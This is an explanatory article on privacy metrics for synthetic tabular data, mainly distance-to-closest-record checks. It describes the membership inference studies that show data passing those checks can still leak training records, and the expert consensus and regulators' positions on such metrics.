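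A raw distance means little, so most versions compare it with the distance between real records. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) measures the share of synthetic records that lie closer to the training set than to a held-out set of the same size. A share near 50% is taken as evidence that the generator treats the two sets alike. In another common version, the synthetic data passes if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training set is at least as large as the 5th percentile for held-out records.

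The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides a synthetic record's distance to the closest training record by its distance to the second closest. It gives extra protection to people with unusual records. If a synthetic record lies 0.1 from one training record and 5 from the next, the ratio is 0.02, which suggests a copy of an isolated record. If the next record is 0.11 away, the ratio is 0.91, and the synthetic record may simply lie in a crowded region.

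These checks are widespread. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Five relied on these checks instead of offering differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect the output.

### Attacks on data that pass

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks to test whether synthetic data that pass the distance checks are private.

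The attacker knows the target record and the program that trains the generator, and has other real data from the same distribution. The attacker trains 1,000 generators, half of them on data that include the target, and counts the synthetic records in each generator's output that match the target on various subsets of columns. A classifier then learns which counts indicate that the target was in the training data. Yao and colleagues measure success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a dataset made with the target above one made without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

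They tested three generators on three tables and produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and table, every dataset passed all the distance checks. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the 100 unusual records they targeted, and at least 0.8 for some. For one combination, a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how the columns depend on one another) trained on US census data, they attacked all 1,000 training records. Every dataset from this combination passed, but the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54.

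Diffusion models gave similar results. Yao and colleagues trained ten generators of each of two kinds, and all 20 datasets passed the DCR test. They then ran an attack that tried to tell 200 training records from 200 other records for each generator, using only generated data. At a threshold that produced no false accusations, the attack identified more than 5% of the training records on most datasets and more than 10% on some. Because the attack was tested on only 200 other records per generator, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 1.5%.

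The average DCR did not rank the datasets by risk either. If larger distances meant more privacy, attacks would be less successful on datasets with a larger average DCR. Yao and colleagues report four correlations, ranging from −0.03 to 0.47. Each is based on only ten datasets, and none differs reliably from zero.

Distance tests can miss a leak of one person's rare value. In the census table, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. If half the generators were trained on the record, an attacker checking only for this value would correctly guess which ones about 96% of the time. But the synthetic rows with the value were not the closest ones to the person's record, because the other columns differed, and every dataset in that setting passed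 the distance tests.

These attacks assume a well-informed attacker, and the generators in the census experiment were trained on only 1,000 records, so the risk for a table of a million people could be much lower. But passing the distance checks does not show that synthetic data is private, because data that passed them still leaked information.

### How a few copies disappear in an average

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 records, of which 20 are exact copies of training records, and the rest are perfect. The effect on each check is as follows:

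- The mean DCR falls by 0.2%.
- The 5th percentile moves to what would otherwise be the 4.8th.
- The share of records closer to the training set than to an equally large held-out set rises from 50% to 50.1%, while chance alone moves it by about 0.5 points.
- The three-sample test with 10,000 held-out points gives Z = −0.25.

None of these would raise suspicion. But if exact matches are otherwise rare, finding 20 among the generated records and none among 10,000 held-out records would happen by chance about one time in a million.

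Tail-based checks use only the smallest distances. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) counts the synthetic records closer to a real record than a chosen low percentile of the distances between real records, and divides that count by the expected number. At the 5th percentile, the 20 copies raise the ratio from 1 to only 1.04. At the 0.1th percentile, where about 10 records are expected, they raise it to 3. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) pairs the average DCR with the share of records almost identical to an original.

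A check based on a percentile of the distances to the training data can miss deliberate copying. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset that passed the checks even though it contained slightly altered copies of all the outliers in the training data. The rest of the dataset was a single common point, repeated five times for every training record. If the outliers are 10% of the training data, their copies make up only 2% of this dataset, so the 5th percentile depends on the repeated point.

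*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that an exact match alone does not prove memorisation, because different people can share the same values, and that a lack of matches does not prove privacy. For example, in a table with only age group, sex and region, almost every synthetic row will match a real one. The number of matches with held-out records shows how many to expect without memorisation.

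### The case for a cheap screen

Distance checks remain popular mainly because they take little computation. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) compared several methods on 33 combinations of tables and generators, with 1,000 training records each. They work for Aindo, which sells a synthetic data generator.

Their own method, ReMIA, trains the generator twice, on two sets of records. It then trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, and measures how often it assigns real records to the right training set. DOMIAS compares the density of the synthetic data around a record with the density of a separate real sample around it. The shadow-model attack is similar to the one Yao and colleagues used.

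| Method | Leaks detected | Generator training runs | Extra real data, relative to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 3 of 33 | 1 | 1 times |
| DOMIAS | 22 of 33 | 1 | 6 times |
| ReMIA | 24 of 33 | 2 | 1 times |
| Shadow models, most unusual record | 19 of 21 | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times |
| Shadow models, typical record | 9 of 21 | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times |

A leak counts as detected if the score exceeds 50% in all four repetitions. Random guessing would meet this criterion about one time in 16, or in about two of the 33 combinations.

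DCR took less than 0.2 seconds and detects blatant copying. When Scassola and colleagues mixed training records into fresh real data, DCR tracked the copied share about as well as the attacks did. For the Bayesian network on the census table, it gave 76%, close to the 78% to 83% of the other methods. In the study by Yao and colleagues, every dataset from that kind of generator and table passed the DCR check. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues compared only the 5th percentiles.

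Most of the other DCR scores in that table were far below 50%, such as 12.5% for one adversarial network. This is probably because poorly fitted records lie far from all real ones, which hides any leak. Meehan and colleagues used cells because of this cancellation.

Shadow models are impractical for some data holders. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week. A fast check can stop an obviously bad release, and the company can run stronger attacks on a sample of releases or on a smaller version of the generator.

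Deleting every synthetic record that matches a training record can itself leak private data, because an attacker can identify training records by their absence from a large enough sample. Ganev and De Cristofaro also attacked systems that let users query the metrics repeatedly. The attacker asks for the number of exact matches, adds a target record to the synthetic data and asks again. If the number rises, the target was in the training data. A longer version of this attack reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. These query attacks threaten services that show the scores to users, but not a data holder who runs the check privately.

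Attacks have limits too, since an attack that fails may just be weak. *CoRTeC* (2026) presents a method for releasing private tables and tests it with four attacks as well as DCR. It also runs a positive control, which presents 900 real training rows as synthetic to check that the attacks can detect copying. Three of the four attacks detected the control on both datasets. An attack that misses such an obvious leak provides little evidence about a real release.

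### Regulators and standards

No regulator or standards body has set a distance at which a synthetic table counts as private. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that almost all of the twelve companies claimed to comply with privacy laws, although no established standard connects these metrics to the laws. In the European Union, an advisory body of data protection authorities set out three criteria for anonymous data: nobody should be able to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that their reconstruction attack violates at least the first two. They also note that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office has stressed the need to protect outliers, which are the records most easily missed in averages.

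The closest thing to a shared position is *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen privacy experts rated a list of recommendations over three rounds in 2024 and agreed that data holders should not use stand-alone similarity metrics, such as DCR, to report privacy. Staff from six privacy and health regulators, in Canada, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, commented on the background report, but their agencies did not endorse it.

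One of the panel's arguments is that a distance over all columns can understate the privacy risk, as it did for the person from the Netherlands. Pilgram and colleagues simulated attackers who match synthetic records to real people in ten health datasets with 20 columns each. The estimated risk was highest when attackers used only some of the columns, and fell sharply when they used all 20.

The panel recommends measuring how much the synthetic data helps an attacker identify members of the training set and infer their sensitive attributes. It also recommends testing every record, because a preselected group of "vulnerable" records may miss some that are at greater risk. The experts were uncertain about the proposed limit of 0.2 for membership risk, the only one of the eleven recommendations they did not endorse.
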